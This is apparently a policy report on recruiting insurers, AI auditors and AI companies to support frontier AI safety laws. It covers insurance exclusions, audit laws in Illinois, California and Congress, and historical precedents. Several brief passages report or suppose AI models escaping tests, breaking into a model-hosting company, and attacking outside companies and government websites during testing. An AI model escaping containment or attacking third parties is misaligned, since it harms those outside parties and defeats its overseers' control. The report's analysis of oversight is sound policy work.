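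Trout's 2025 article offers an explanation for why insurers reduced harm in some industries and failed in others. In its account, buying insurance has two opposing effects. Moral hazard makes a company less careful than it would be without insurance, while the insurer's inspections, conditions and research reduce losses. Insurance reduces harm overall only when the insurer's efforts prevent more harm than moral hazard adds. The company must also have been taking too little care before it was insured, because otherwise the insurer has nothing to improve.

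Trout calls the causes of such a shortfall distortions, and he finds several in the frontier AI industry:

- A developer may be unable to pay for the worst harm it could cause. With $50 billion in assets, it would lose at most a tenth of the cost of a $500 billion disaster. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. If it has to buy insurance, its premiums make it pay for some of the risk in advance.
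- Developers are racing for market share, which rewards capability more than safety. When one of them pays for safety research, its rivals can often use the results.
- A serious accident would damage the reputation of every AI company, but each would prefer the others to pay for preventing it.
- Founders of young companies tend to be overconfident and to neglect rare disasters, and venture investors reward them for taking risks.

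He also considers whether governments would rescue developers after a catastrophe, since a company that expects a bailout has less reason to be careful.

These distortions matter most for rare accidents that cost more than $100 million and hurt people who aren't the company's customers, and so can't respond by taking their business elsewhere. Research on pollution gives this some support. Insurance for oil spills and leaking storage tanks appears to have reduced harm, while insurance for small, frequent pollution sometimes seems to have increased it. Trout's AI examples include a model that escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes before anyone stops it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though CSIS reports that neither this nor similar incidents that summer caused substantial harm.

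Insurance is less suited to deliberate misuse. Nobody can insure against the consequences of their own crimes, and insurers find it harder to reduce losses that criminals cause. Insurers would therefore have less to contribute against terrorists who use AI to make a weapon, which is one of the main fears behind frontier safety laws.

Insurers do not always take opportunities to reduce harm. Trout finds that they try harder when they have a few large policies than when they have many small ones, and people in the industry told him that policies above about $100 million get disproportionate attention. Specialised insurers and mutuals have the best records of doing so. Liability should also be clear and strict, so that preventing an accident is a better investment than hiring lawyers to avoid blame.

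Trout thinks insurers could considerably reduce harm from frontier AI but probably won't unless governments intervene. He proposes compulsory insurance for a few major developers, covering only catastrophic risks and ideally provided by one mutual that the developers own. He would not let a developer meet the requirement with a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because a captive has too little independence to restrain the developer. He thinks a broad requirement with low limits and few conditions would be worse.

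Nuclear power is Trout's best evidence that insurers can price a catastrophe. In the 1970s, insurers estimated one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, while the latest government report at the time estimated one per 20,000. According to Trout, the insurers' figure turned out to be roughly right. AI is harder to insure in some respects. CSIS points out that the United States has about a hundred commercial reactors in known places under one federal regulator, whereas a single AI model may run inside thousands of unrelated businesses. Trout accepts that insurers do badly with dangers nobody has thought of, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001.

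His proposal could reduce accidents but add little to the political constituency for binding rules. A developers' mutual would belong to the same companies that stricter rules would bind, so it might enforce safety standards on its members and still lobby against new laws. A single compulsory insurer could also shut out new developers. The check for regulatory capture found the same risk in compulsory insurance generally.

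### Where insurers stood in 2026

Three large insurers, AIG, WR Berkley and Great American, each asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard business policies. WR Berkley's wording would bar any claim over the "actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover because of an accusation alone. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusion, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*.

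In January 2026 Verisk, whose policy wording most American commercial insurers use, made it easier for them to exclude generative AI by publishing standard forms. Form CG 40 47 removes generative AI from cover for both bodily injury and "advertising injury", which includes defamation and copyright claims. Form CG 40 48 removes it only from cover for advertising injury. More than 60 insurance groups have filed for AI exclusions, and CSIS cites a news report from April that state regulators had approved over 80% of insurers' requests. These figures do not show how many businesses have lost cover, since insurers may not use the exclusions that regulators approve. In July Verisk confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

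Insurers fear thousands of simultaneous claims from a fault in one widely used AI model more than they fear one very large loss. Kevin Kalinich, an executive at the insurance broker Aon, told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from a single company. In October 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, assessed generative AI against nine standard criteria for whether a risk is insurable. Generative AI failed three outright, including those on the largest possible loss and on how much the customer knows that the insurer doesn't. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed its market and found that insurers often could not tell whether a customer used AI.

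Two insurance law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, think such worries are exaggerated. They say existing policies already pay some AI claims and a dedicated market will develop, as it did for cyber risk. Several new products support their view. AIUC offers up to $50 million of cover to customers certified against its own safety standard, AIUC-1, which involves outside tests every quarter. Armilla, another specialist, offers up to $25 million. CFC, an established insurer, added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June. *AI should inform underwriting decisions, not make them* (Sellers, 2026) reported in November that the head of CFC's American business said brokers wanted clear answers about AI cover.

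These limits are still small. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case.

The most promising insurance product for a safety campaign is international insurer QBE's cover for fines under the EU AI Act, which pays only if the customer can show that it followed the Act's governance requirements. Without the Act, there would be no fines to insure and no legal standard for checking customers. QBE therefore has a modest commercial interest in keeping the law in force, though its customers would be better off if the law had no fines.

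Sceptics of AI laws could reasonably want to wait and see whether exclusions make AI safer without legislation. Riedenstein argues that companies will adopt stronger safety standards if they can't get insurance otherwise, and AI Central describes exclusions as a form of regulation that could move faster than any government. But a blanket exclusion treats careful and careless customers alike, so it gives nobody a discount for taking precautions. It also falls mainly on businesses that use AI, which might become allies of a safety campaign. The developer has less to worry about. OpenAI's standard business terms, for example, limit most of its liability to what the customer paid over the previous 12 months.

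### Whether insurers are lobbying for AI safety rules

Kalinich told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2025 that insurers' standards could act as guardrails and that companies adopted AI faster where they governed it well. A year later, 37 authors from AIUC, Aon, QBE, the insurer Generali and other organisations, with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, recommended a voluntary database of AI incidents. Both efforts promote better information and risk management, which is useful to a safety campaign, but they don't show that an insurer has lobbied for a binding safety rule on frontier developers.

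Organisers should not assume that insurers already support the campaign. Before asking an insurer to testify, they should read the lobbying disclosures and committee witness lists for the laws in California, New York and Illinois, which would show whether insurers supported the laws, opposed them or stayed away.

An insurance association's support for "AI regulation" may also concern rules on insurers' own use of AI to set prices and handle claims, which their regulators want to control. About half the states have adopted a model bulletin on the subject from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the state regulators' association, according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*. In December 2026 Connecticut proposed that insurers keep testing their AI systems and be able to halt unauthorised actions (Rodriguez 2026, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting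 and claims*). An association might fight a broad AI bill to protect its members from such duties, even if it would welcome safety requirements for frontier developers. Campaigners can avoid that conflict by limiting the bill to frontier developers.

The industry is divided too. Wood (2026), in *AI regulation backed by brokers as underwriter warns on overreach*, reported that three brokers in Australia and New Zealand wanted governments to set limits on AI. One of them, Mark Luckin of Lockton, said that insurance lacked the necessary influence and authority. The chief executive of an underwriting agency thought that regulators could not keep up and that the industry was better placed to control the risk. In an informal LinkedIn poll on who should slow AI down, 47% chose government regulation, 18% industry self-governance and 6% insurance policies, while 29% thought no slowdown was realistic.

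Four people and a poll that anyone could answer are weak evidence about the industry, but there is a plausible reason for the split. Brokers arrange cover but do not pay the claims, so exclusions leave them with less to sell. Kalinich also works for a broker. Underwriting businesses decide which risks to accept and may not want a regulator to take over that decision. Brokers and the specialists that sell explicit AI cover are probably easier to recruit than large insurers with an exclusion already approved, although the specialists are small and have less political influence.

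### What to offer insurers, and what it costs

CSIS makes four proposals for bringing insurers back. It wants a national database of AI incidents and licences for independent organisations that verify AI systems against agreed standards. It also wants federal and state officials to review the exclusions together, and Congress to prepare a government backstop for catastrophic losses. The non-profit Fathom, which developed the idea of licensed verifiers, sponsored the research, so CSIS's support for that proposal is not independent evidence. The list is still useful for an organiser who might meet with insurers.

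Incident data is the easiest thing to offer insurers. CSIS proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, collect voluntary reports of ordinary incidents. The model is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers send it tens of thousands of reports a year because it removes their names and gives them some protection from punishment. CSIS thinks reporting should be compulsory for severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. Illinois already requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Schwarcz and Wolff, who doubt that insurers will make AI safer, also want compulsory, standardised incident data. A reporting bill could therefore attract people who disagree about much else in this debate.

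CSIS suggests protecting incident reports from public records requests and from use in lawsuits. That would encourage companies to report honestly, but it could also hide evidence from victims and prevent the public from checking whether a rule works. A bill could protect reports of near misses while requiring the agency to publish the causes and numbers of serious incidents.

Insurers also want a standard they can check customers against, which would help them charge less for safer systems instead of excluding AI altogether. They may want to write the standard themselves, as fire underwriters did, and AIUC would profit if a state adopted its standard, AIUC-1. Legislators can reduce this advantage by defining the safety results they want and accepting any standard that achieves them.

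Clear liability is a larger concession to negotiate. Trout suggests no-fault liability for AI catastrophes, so that victims would not have to prove the developer was negligent. Insurers could then spend less on legal disputes and more on preventing harm. He compares this to American laws of the 1910s that made employers clearly liable for injuries at work. Insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into workplaces, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, though others were also making factories safer.

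In return for accepting such liability, insurers and developers would probably ask the government to cover the largest losses. CSIS recommends a system like that for American nuclear power. The July 2026 report sketches a version in which private insurance pays roughly the first $500 million and an industry fund pays the next layer, in the low tens of billions. If a disaster cost $40 billion and the industry fund held $20 billion, taxpayers would pay the remaining $19.5 billion. The more the public pays, the less a developer loses by being careless. Trout cites evidence that the federal terrorism insurance programme weakened insurers' incentives in this way.

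Before agreeing to confidentiality or a public backstop, an organiser should ask what the insurer will do in return. The insurer could publicly name the exclusion it would withdraw if the bill passed, or state how much cover it would offer and on what conditions. Such a promise would tie the insurer's business to the rule. If the insurer gets the backstop without committing to offer cover, the public would take on the risk and might get no new insurance.

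## Organise the auditors and evaluators whose work the rules create

Auditors are likely to defend an audit law more reliably than insurers would, because an insurer that finds AI too risky can exclude it from its policies and keep selling other kinds of cover. Once a legislature requires audits, a firm that only audits frontier developers depends on that requirement for its income, and its employees depend on it for their jobs. But the law has to pass first, and few people audit frontier developers yet.

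Without a legal requirement, a developer decides whether an evaluator gets access and what it can examine, and can often influence what the evaluator publishes. An evaluator can't safely hire staff for work that its customer may cancel next month. A law requiring annual audits makes demand predictable, so firms train people and build testing tools that have few other uses. Those investments lose value if the legislature repeals the law, which gives the firms a reason to defend it. This kind of policy feedback has already happened in accounting.

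### How Sarbanes-Oxley changed what accountants defended

American law already required public companies to hire outside auditors when the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts and soon collapsed too. The accounting profession lobbied against a tough Senate reform bill in spring 2002, but after the telecoms company WorldCom disclosed a huge fraud, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act that July with almost no opposition.

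The Sarbanes-Oxley Act took some business away from accounting firms by barring them from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audited. It also put them under a new regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. But Section 404 created a lot of new work. It required managers to assess their company's internal controls, the procedures that should catch errors and fraud, and outside auditors to examine those controls too.

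Audit fees rose sharply. Financial Executives International, an association of finance officers, surveyed 217 companies in 2005 and found that they had paid auditors an average of $1.3 million for the first year's work on internal controls, on top of the ordinary audit. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office reported that companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, while those worth more than $1 billion paid 13 cents. Part of the increase had causes other than the Act. Andersen's collapse had left only four large audit firms, and the scandals had made auditors more cautious.

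Business groups soon asked Congress to exempt small companies from the auditor's examination of internal controls. Investor groups and the Center for Audit Quality, which the accounting profession set up in 2007, opposed the exemption. But in 2010 Congress permanently exempted companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares, and two years later it exempted many newly listed companies for up to five years. Large companies still have to comply.

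Not all auditors defended the Act. Beckstead and Watts, a small Nevada accounting firm that the new regulator had criticised, joined a lawsuit to have the regulator declared unconstitutional. In 2010 the Supreme Court made the regulator's board members easier to remove but let the regulator continue operating.

The precedent is encouraging for a safety campaign, since a profession that had fought the reform later defended a central part of it. But the auditors could not save the requirement for small companies, which paid the most relative to their size and had a sympathetic case. An AI audit law that covered start-ups would invite the same attack, and auditors would be likely to lose there too. The comparison is weaker as a guide to creating a profession, because American accountancy was large and well organised long before 2002.

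### Who evaluates frontier AI

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is a convenient guide to the field as well as a proposal for it. Some of its 48 authors work for organisations that test models, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Others come from universities, policy institutes and the insurance start-up AIUC, and one works for UL Solutions, the successor to the fire insurers' Underwriters' Laboratories. Dean Ball, the critic of AI safety agencies, is also an author. The authors don't necessarily endorse every claim in the paper.

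They define frontier AI auditing as outsiders rigorously checking developers' safety and security claims and evaluating the developers' systems and practices against relevant standards. This would require secure access to confidential information, including training processes, governance records and interviews with staff. Auditors would examine the whole company, because a model used only internally can still cause harm.

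The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which tell a reader how much confidence an audit deserves:

- AAL-1 matches the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mostly reports on a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI.
- AAL-2 gives the auditor more confidential information, relies less on the company's word and looks at risks across the company. They want the leading developers to reach it soon.
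- AAL-3 and AAL-4 would have auditors take still less on trust. At the highest level an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

Drafters could use the levels to specify what kind of audit a law requires, because the levels describe the access an auditor must have. Today, drafters can't sensibly demand more than the equivalent of AAL-2.

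Brundage and colleagues make eight recommendations. Two would bring auditors customers even without a general audit law. Governments could require audits of the AI systems they buy, and could require frontier developers who sell to them to hold explicit insurance for AI risks. The paper also recommends public assessments of audit quality and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that Sarbanes-Oxley created. The other four recommendations are an accreditation programme, legal protection for good-faith auditing and safety research, research into making AI systems easier to audit, and early trials of the two highest levels. Several of the authors' employers could win work from these proposals. An accreditation programme could also protect them from new competitors if they wrote its entry requirements.

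They also want audits to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Including social harms would interest parents' groups and give auditors more work. It would also extend audits well beyond catastrophic risk, the kind of expansion that sceptics of AI regulation expect.

In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in favour of standards for independent evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. The signatories, who included a former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, urged developers to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. They also suggested that developers give several evaluation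 groups the same access as in-house safety staff.

The letter gives an organiser a list of people to call, but its requests are to companies, so a signature doesn't show that someone would lobby for a binding rule. Some signatories may be unable to lobby much. METR is a non-profit, and American law limits how much charities can lobby.

In the same month, a new AI evaluation group launched in New York before an audience of UN officials. It invited Jerry McNerney, a California state senator who had written a law on AI verifiers, to give the closing remarks, and he called on governments and leading AI companies to set up standards committees. Finland's foreign ministry says nearly 30 countries have supported a joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations. The statement doesn't require developers to admit evaluators, but Canada's ambassador to the UN suggested that mid-sized countries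 could combine their economic weight with California's to press the largest companies to follow it.

Evaluators also have public support in California, where about three in four people surveyed by the Carnegie Endowment in spring 2026 said that government should require testing of advanced models.

### What the audit laws require

A year before these events, California dropped compulsory audits from SB 53, its main frontier AI law. The bill originally required independent audits from 2030, but its author removed the requirement, among other changes, to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Illinois then included an audit requirement in SB 315, enacted in 2026. IAPP's *A view from DC* calls this requirement the main difference between the Illinois law and the similar ones in California and New York.

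California returned to the subject with two bills. McNerney wrote SB 813, which concerns "independent verification organizations", or verifiers, that the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote AB 1405, which creates a public registry of AI auditors. MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026) reported that they amended the bills in June to work together. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both in September.

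The table compares these laws with the July version of the federal FRONTIER Act. The bill has separate requirements for large and very large developers, based on their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act, large developers | FRONTIER Act, very large developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law | Law | Bill | Bill |
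| Who must be audited | Frontier developers | Nobody | Those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending |
| By whom | An independent third party | A registered auditor, if a developer chooses an audit of its compliance with state law | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | A federally licensed verifier |
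| How often | Every year | No schedule | Every year | Continuously, with a report at least every six months |
| From when | – | Verifier criteria due by January 2028; auditors must register from January 2029 | One year after enactment | One year after the government licenses a verifier with room for a client |
| Penalty | – | For auditors: removal from the registry and referral for enforcement | For developers: up to $1 million per violation per day | For developers: up to $1 million per violation per day |

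The Illinois column is based on Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*. The article doesn't give the law's start date or penalty, so anyone relying on the law should check the statute for both. According to the article, Virginia has ordered a study of how to license verifiers, which could lead to a bill in early 2027.

#### California has regulated auditors before giving them clients

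Neither of the two California laws requires AI developers to be audited, although people sometimes describe them as an audit mandate. A clause in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states that the law does not require anyone who develops or operates AI to hire a verifier or undergo an audit. AB 1405 forbids unregistered people to sell audits of compliance with state law, but does not require developers to buy one.

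The laws still give developers a small reason to pay for an audit. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, a court may treat an audit to a recognised standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence. SB 813 once offered a much stronger reason. Under an earlier version, whose summary is preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a court would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved private body had certified its model. Verifiers would probably have found customers quickly, but people harmed by a certified model would have had a harder case to prove. The final version passed its last Senate vote by 37 to 0.

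AB 1405 also became weaker before it reached the governor. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the enacted law only bars them from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. The law also partly exempts licensed accountants from its reporting and independence rules because they already answer to a state board. This exemption suggests that legislators expect accounting firms to enter the market.

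Accounting firms would change the constituency because they have clients in every industry and long experience of lobbying, which specialist evaluators lack. They are also more used to reviewing a company's procedures than to testing AI models. The law could let an accounting firm lead an audit but require specialists to carry out the technical tests.

#### The FRONTIER Act would create two kinds of work

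The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to have an annual compliance audit. The auditor would check whether the company had followed its own published safety framework, describe any departures from it and assess the company's internal controls. The company would publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. A company could pass by making undemanding promises and keeping them, so the bill also directs a new Under Secretary of Commerce to set minimum requirements for the frameworks.

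A very large developer would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether its framework was good enough. A model's expected benefits would have to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing, in certain ways, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The verifier would have access to the developer's staff, systems and unredacted records. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's development or use.

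Under the bill, nobody could sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by the verifier's wilful misconduct. Without this immunity, insurers might refuse to cover verifiers, and few firms would take the job if one mistake could bankrupt them. But immunity also gives verifiers less to lose by doing the job badly. The bill partly makes up for this by revoking a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to fall short, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice.

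Very large developers would have no obligations to verifiers until a year after the government licensed a verifier with room for a client. An administration that disliked the law could therefore delay those obligations by issuing no licences. Prospective verifiers would have a strong reason to press for the first licence, so they should be organised before the bill passes.

Auditors and safety campaigners may have different interests in preemption. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the Illinois, California and New York frontier laws as targets of the bill's preemption clause. Auditors could welcome replacing these laws with a federal rule, because a national requirement with reports every six months would probably earn them more than an annual audit in Illinois. Campaigners might oppose it because states could no longer respond if the federal rule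 proved weak. As a condition of working together, campaigners could ask auditors to back Trahan's later proposal to let stricter state laws stand.

### What California's expert group recommended

Newsom ordered faster work on both California laws on 18 September, after AI agents attacked outside companies and government websites during tests. He wanted the criteria for verifiers by May 2027 and the main work on the registry by that December, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. He also asked four experts whether developers should have to accept permanent on-site auditors. The experts were Jason Goldman, a former White House official who had worked at Google and Twitter, and the professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich.

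The recommendations, which Newsom released on 18 November, would give auditors the clients that SB 813 did not. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state would set baseline safety standards and require companies to undergo independent testing throughout the training, development and deployment of their models. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its successors. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the experts want the state to license auditors, withdraw licences from those that lack independence or skill, and consider assigning auditors to companies.

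They also propose a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors, which would fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service. Researchers who used the service would have their own reason to defend the audit requirement. But a percentage surcharge would also give developers slightly more reason to ask for less audit work. If the state added 10% to every audit bill, a developer would pay $50,000 more in surcharge on a $5 million audit than on a $4.5 million one. A flat charge on each developer could raise the same money without that effect.

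None of this is law, but legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. CalMatters quotes no similar promise about audits, so auditors who want an audit requirement will have to ask for it.

### Who is already organised

So far, the visible campaigning for audit laws has come largely from groups that don't sell audits. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), a legislative analysis from January, lists the non-profit Fathom as the bill's source, which in California means the group that proposed it. Fathom also welcomed the FRONTIER Act, particularly its plan for a competitive market of verifiers. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic and investment organisation, wrote to Bauer-Kahan in June to support both California bills. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy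 group, testified for them and advised on the wording of the Illinois law.

These groups acted as the determined campaigners that Wilson thought such laws usually need. Their support shows that an audit law can pass without a profession behind it, but the law might not survive a well-funded attempt to repeal it, because donors may by then be funding other causes.

The next step is a trade association for evaluators, which could recruit from the September letter and later from California's registry. A firm that testifies for a strict law on its own may annoy the developers whose models it needs to examine. An association can testify for all its members, so no developer can punish one of them for it. Members could agree to publish their methods and conflicts of interest, which would make their evidence more credible to legislators and exclude firms that wanted only the fees.

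### Why auditors alone are not enough

Even a strict federal law would create only a small industry. Suppose, using invented figures, that six developers count as very large and ten more as large. If each of the 16 pays $1 million a year for a compliance audit, and the six pay another $9 million each for continuous assessment, auditors and verifiers would earn $70 million a year. At $350,000 per employee, including equipment and overheads, that would support 200 jobs. Tripling the fees would still support only 600, too few to swing an election in any congressional district. These workers would be valuable for their expertise, because when a developer's engineers tell legislators that a test is impossible, the legislators need to hear from someone else who has tried it.

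Skilled people are also in short supply. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, has advised policymakers that evaluating AI properly takes experts in fields as different as mental health and cybersecurity. The FRONTIER Act implicitly accounts for the shortage. It delays its strictest duty until a verifier has room for a client, and calls for an annual government report on how many verifiers exist and what keeps others out. If only two firms qualify, they can charge high prices, and the government will hesitate to revoke either firm's licence.

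This shortage gives opponents of early audit laws a reasonable argument. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that AB 1405 was premature because the field had no objective standards for judging auditors. According to a hearing summary on Citizen Portal, she warned that a registry without such standards would produce unreliable audits and create distrust. She was speaking about an earlier draft. SB 813 now requires the state to develop criteria for verifiers, but most auditors on the registry will not have to meet them.

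People who favour oversight share some of her doubts. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the most important requirements in a federal plan proposed by OpenAI, including third-party audits, relied on methods that did not yet exist. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls the assessment of AI systems an open technical and policy challenge, because it is hard to build tests that measure what the tester intends. Under the FRONTIER Act's standard, for example, verifiers have no accepted way to weigh a model's benefits against a small chance of mass death, so two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

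Legislators can now require the checks that auditors already know how to do, such as whether a developer ran the tests it promised and whether its safeguards resist a determined attacker. This is more practical than waiting for better methods, because few firms will invest in developing those methods without customers. Requirements for broader judgements about acceptable risk can wait until there is evidence that different auditors reach similar results.

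Auditors' dependence on developers is harder to fix, and it affects the auditors' politics as well as their findings. Bauer-Kahan said evaluators had told her they had to be careful because they wanted companies to let them back in. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers. If audits are compulsory, a developer must have an auditor but may still be able to choose which one. Auditors who depend on being chosen may defend the existence of an audit law while quietly supporting their clients' requests to weaken it.

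Requiring audits by law can also make them worse. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology argues that companies do the minimum when they are assessed only to satisfy the law, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. The history of Sarbanes-Oxley gives his argument some support. Companies complained that auditors were documenting trivial controls at great expense, and in 2007 the oversight board replaced its original standard with one that directed auditors to the most serious risks.

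Brundage and colleagues warn that a yearly audit's findings can also become misleading within days or weeks, because developers change their models so often. A developer that must pass one audit a year could prepare carefully for it and relax afterwards. The FRONTIER Act requires the largest companies' verifiers to report within seven days if new information invalidates an earlier finding. Such continuous work is worth its extra cost only if the reports lead developers to fix problems that a yearly audit would have missed.

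## Work with AI companies that would gain from stricter rules

A developer that wants a safety law has a larger lobbying budget than any audit firm, and engineers who can tell legislators that a test is feasible. Its support also leaves the law with one fewer opponent. In the invented example, the five developers would each lose $100 million, so together they had nearly 17 times as much at stake as the ten audit firms. Suppose one of the five already did the required testing and would gain $40 million from the rule. It would have more at stake than all the audit firms combined, and the four remaining opponents would have less than six times as much at stake as the supporters.

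### Why a company might want to be regulated

A company may gain from a stricter rule if it already meets the standard. If it pays for outside testing and its rivals don't, a law that requires testing costs it little and makes its rivals pay too. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had both promised to admit outside evaluators before OpenAI backed a federal requirement to do so. This motive usually doesn't lead a company to support rules stricter than its current practice.

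A company may also support stricter rules to raise its rivals' costs. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a company can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if it raises competitors' costs more and the market price rises by more than the company's own cost. For example, a rule might add $1 a month to a large developer's cost of serving each customer and $3 to a smaller rival's. If the rival raises its monthly price by $2 to stay in business, the large developer can match the increase and earn an extra $1 per customer. A campaign should worry most about this motive, because the gain comes entirely from customers who pay more.

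Finally, a company may fear that a rival's accident will ruin the whole industry's reputation. After a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical companies set up a voluntary safety programme called Responsible Care. Andrew King and Michael Lenox reported in 2000 that its members had improved their environmental performance more slowly than companies outside it. The programme had no real penalties at the time, so a careless member could benefit from the reputation that other members' efforts had earned. A company with this fear has reason to prefer a binding rule to a pledge, because only the rule would restrain its rival.

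Firms that sell safety and security tools have a simpler interest, because rules that require protection bring them customers. They have little record of lobbying on AI. HackerOne, which pays outside hackers to find flaws in its customers' systems, joined a trade group in asking the US Copyright Office to protect people who test AI models from copyright claims. The Office refused in October 2024. HackerOne was asking the government to permit testing, which is much easier than asking it to require testing, because permission costs the firm's own customers nothing.

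An advocate's stake in an AI safety company caused trouble for California's SB 1047. Dan Hendrycks directed the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill, and had co-founded Gray Swan, a start-up that sells AI safety and security services. In July 2024, opponents pointed out that Gray Swan could profit from the bill's audit requirement, and Hendrycks said he would give up his shares. He might have avoided the dispute by giving them up before the campaign began.

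### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont, the American chemical manufacturer, is the best-known company to go from opposing regulation of its own products to supporting it. It made about a quarter of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont disputed the evidence but told Congress that it would stop making CFCs if credible science showed that they threatened health.

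The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. DuPont looked for substitutes while it expected further rules, then largely stopped in about 1980, as those rules came to seem less likely. It also helped organise an industry alliance against them. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and American regulators were under a court deadline to decide whether to act. In September 1986, DuPont and the alliance endorsed international limits. A year later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halve CFC production by the end of the century.

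DuPont still opposed a complete phase-out. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to three senators that the science did not justify drastic cuts. On 15 March a panel organised by NASA reported that ozone had already declined over much of the northern hemisphere. DuPont announced on 24 March that it would stop making CFCs, and in 1990 governments agreed to end production in developed countries by 2000.

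Historians disagree about how far profit explains this. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that DuPont's strategy served its commercial interests. CFCs were a cheap commodity that many companies could make, while the substitutes would sell for several times as much and only a few companies had the research to produce them. An international treaty would also bind European producers, which the American aerosol ban had not covered. In an earlier article, Maxwell and Kenneth Oye used the case to show that environmental rules last when the regulated companies gain from them, and named such situations after Stigler.

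Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) rejects the popular story that DuPont supported limits because it had substitutes ready. The company had neglected research on substitutes for years, and its British rival ICI was opening a plant for the main new refrigerant at about the same time as DuPont. The timing of the 1988 decision also counts against a purely commercial explanation. DuPont had a public promise to keep, and in the three weeks after Heckert's letter the evidence changed but the market for substitutes did not.

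Profit explains the 1986 decision better. By then DuPont expected some regulation and had reason to want rules that also covered its foreign competitors. In both accounts, the threat of a rule came before DuPont's support and gave the company a reason to invest in substitutes. Once it had invested, it stood to lose money if governments decided against regulating.

DuPont's interests and the public's later diverged. Some of its substitutes for CFCs also damaged the ozone layer, though much less, and the industry lobbied for rules that would let it sell them for decades. Others turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. By the time Congress restricted these gases in 2020, Chemours, a company spun off from DuPont, had patented replacements and supported the restrictions.

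### What OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both took positions on federal rules in autumn 2026, and both signed a White House accord. The table separates what the company would do under each proposal from the limits the proposal would put on other people.

| | FRONTIER Act audits, backed by OpenAI | Anthropic's draft bill | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | If Congress passes the bill | If Congress passes the bill | None |
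| What the company must do | Let outsiders assess its models and practices | Test models, publish safety plans, report incidents and admit evaluators | Set up internal controls, an internal checking team, an external auditor and a board committee |
| Limits on others | In the July version, states could not add duties in the same areas | States would lose some laws, and federal officials would need a court order to halt a model | None |
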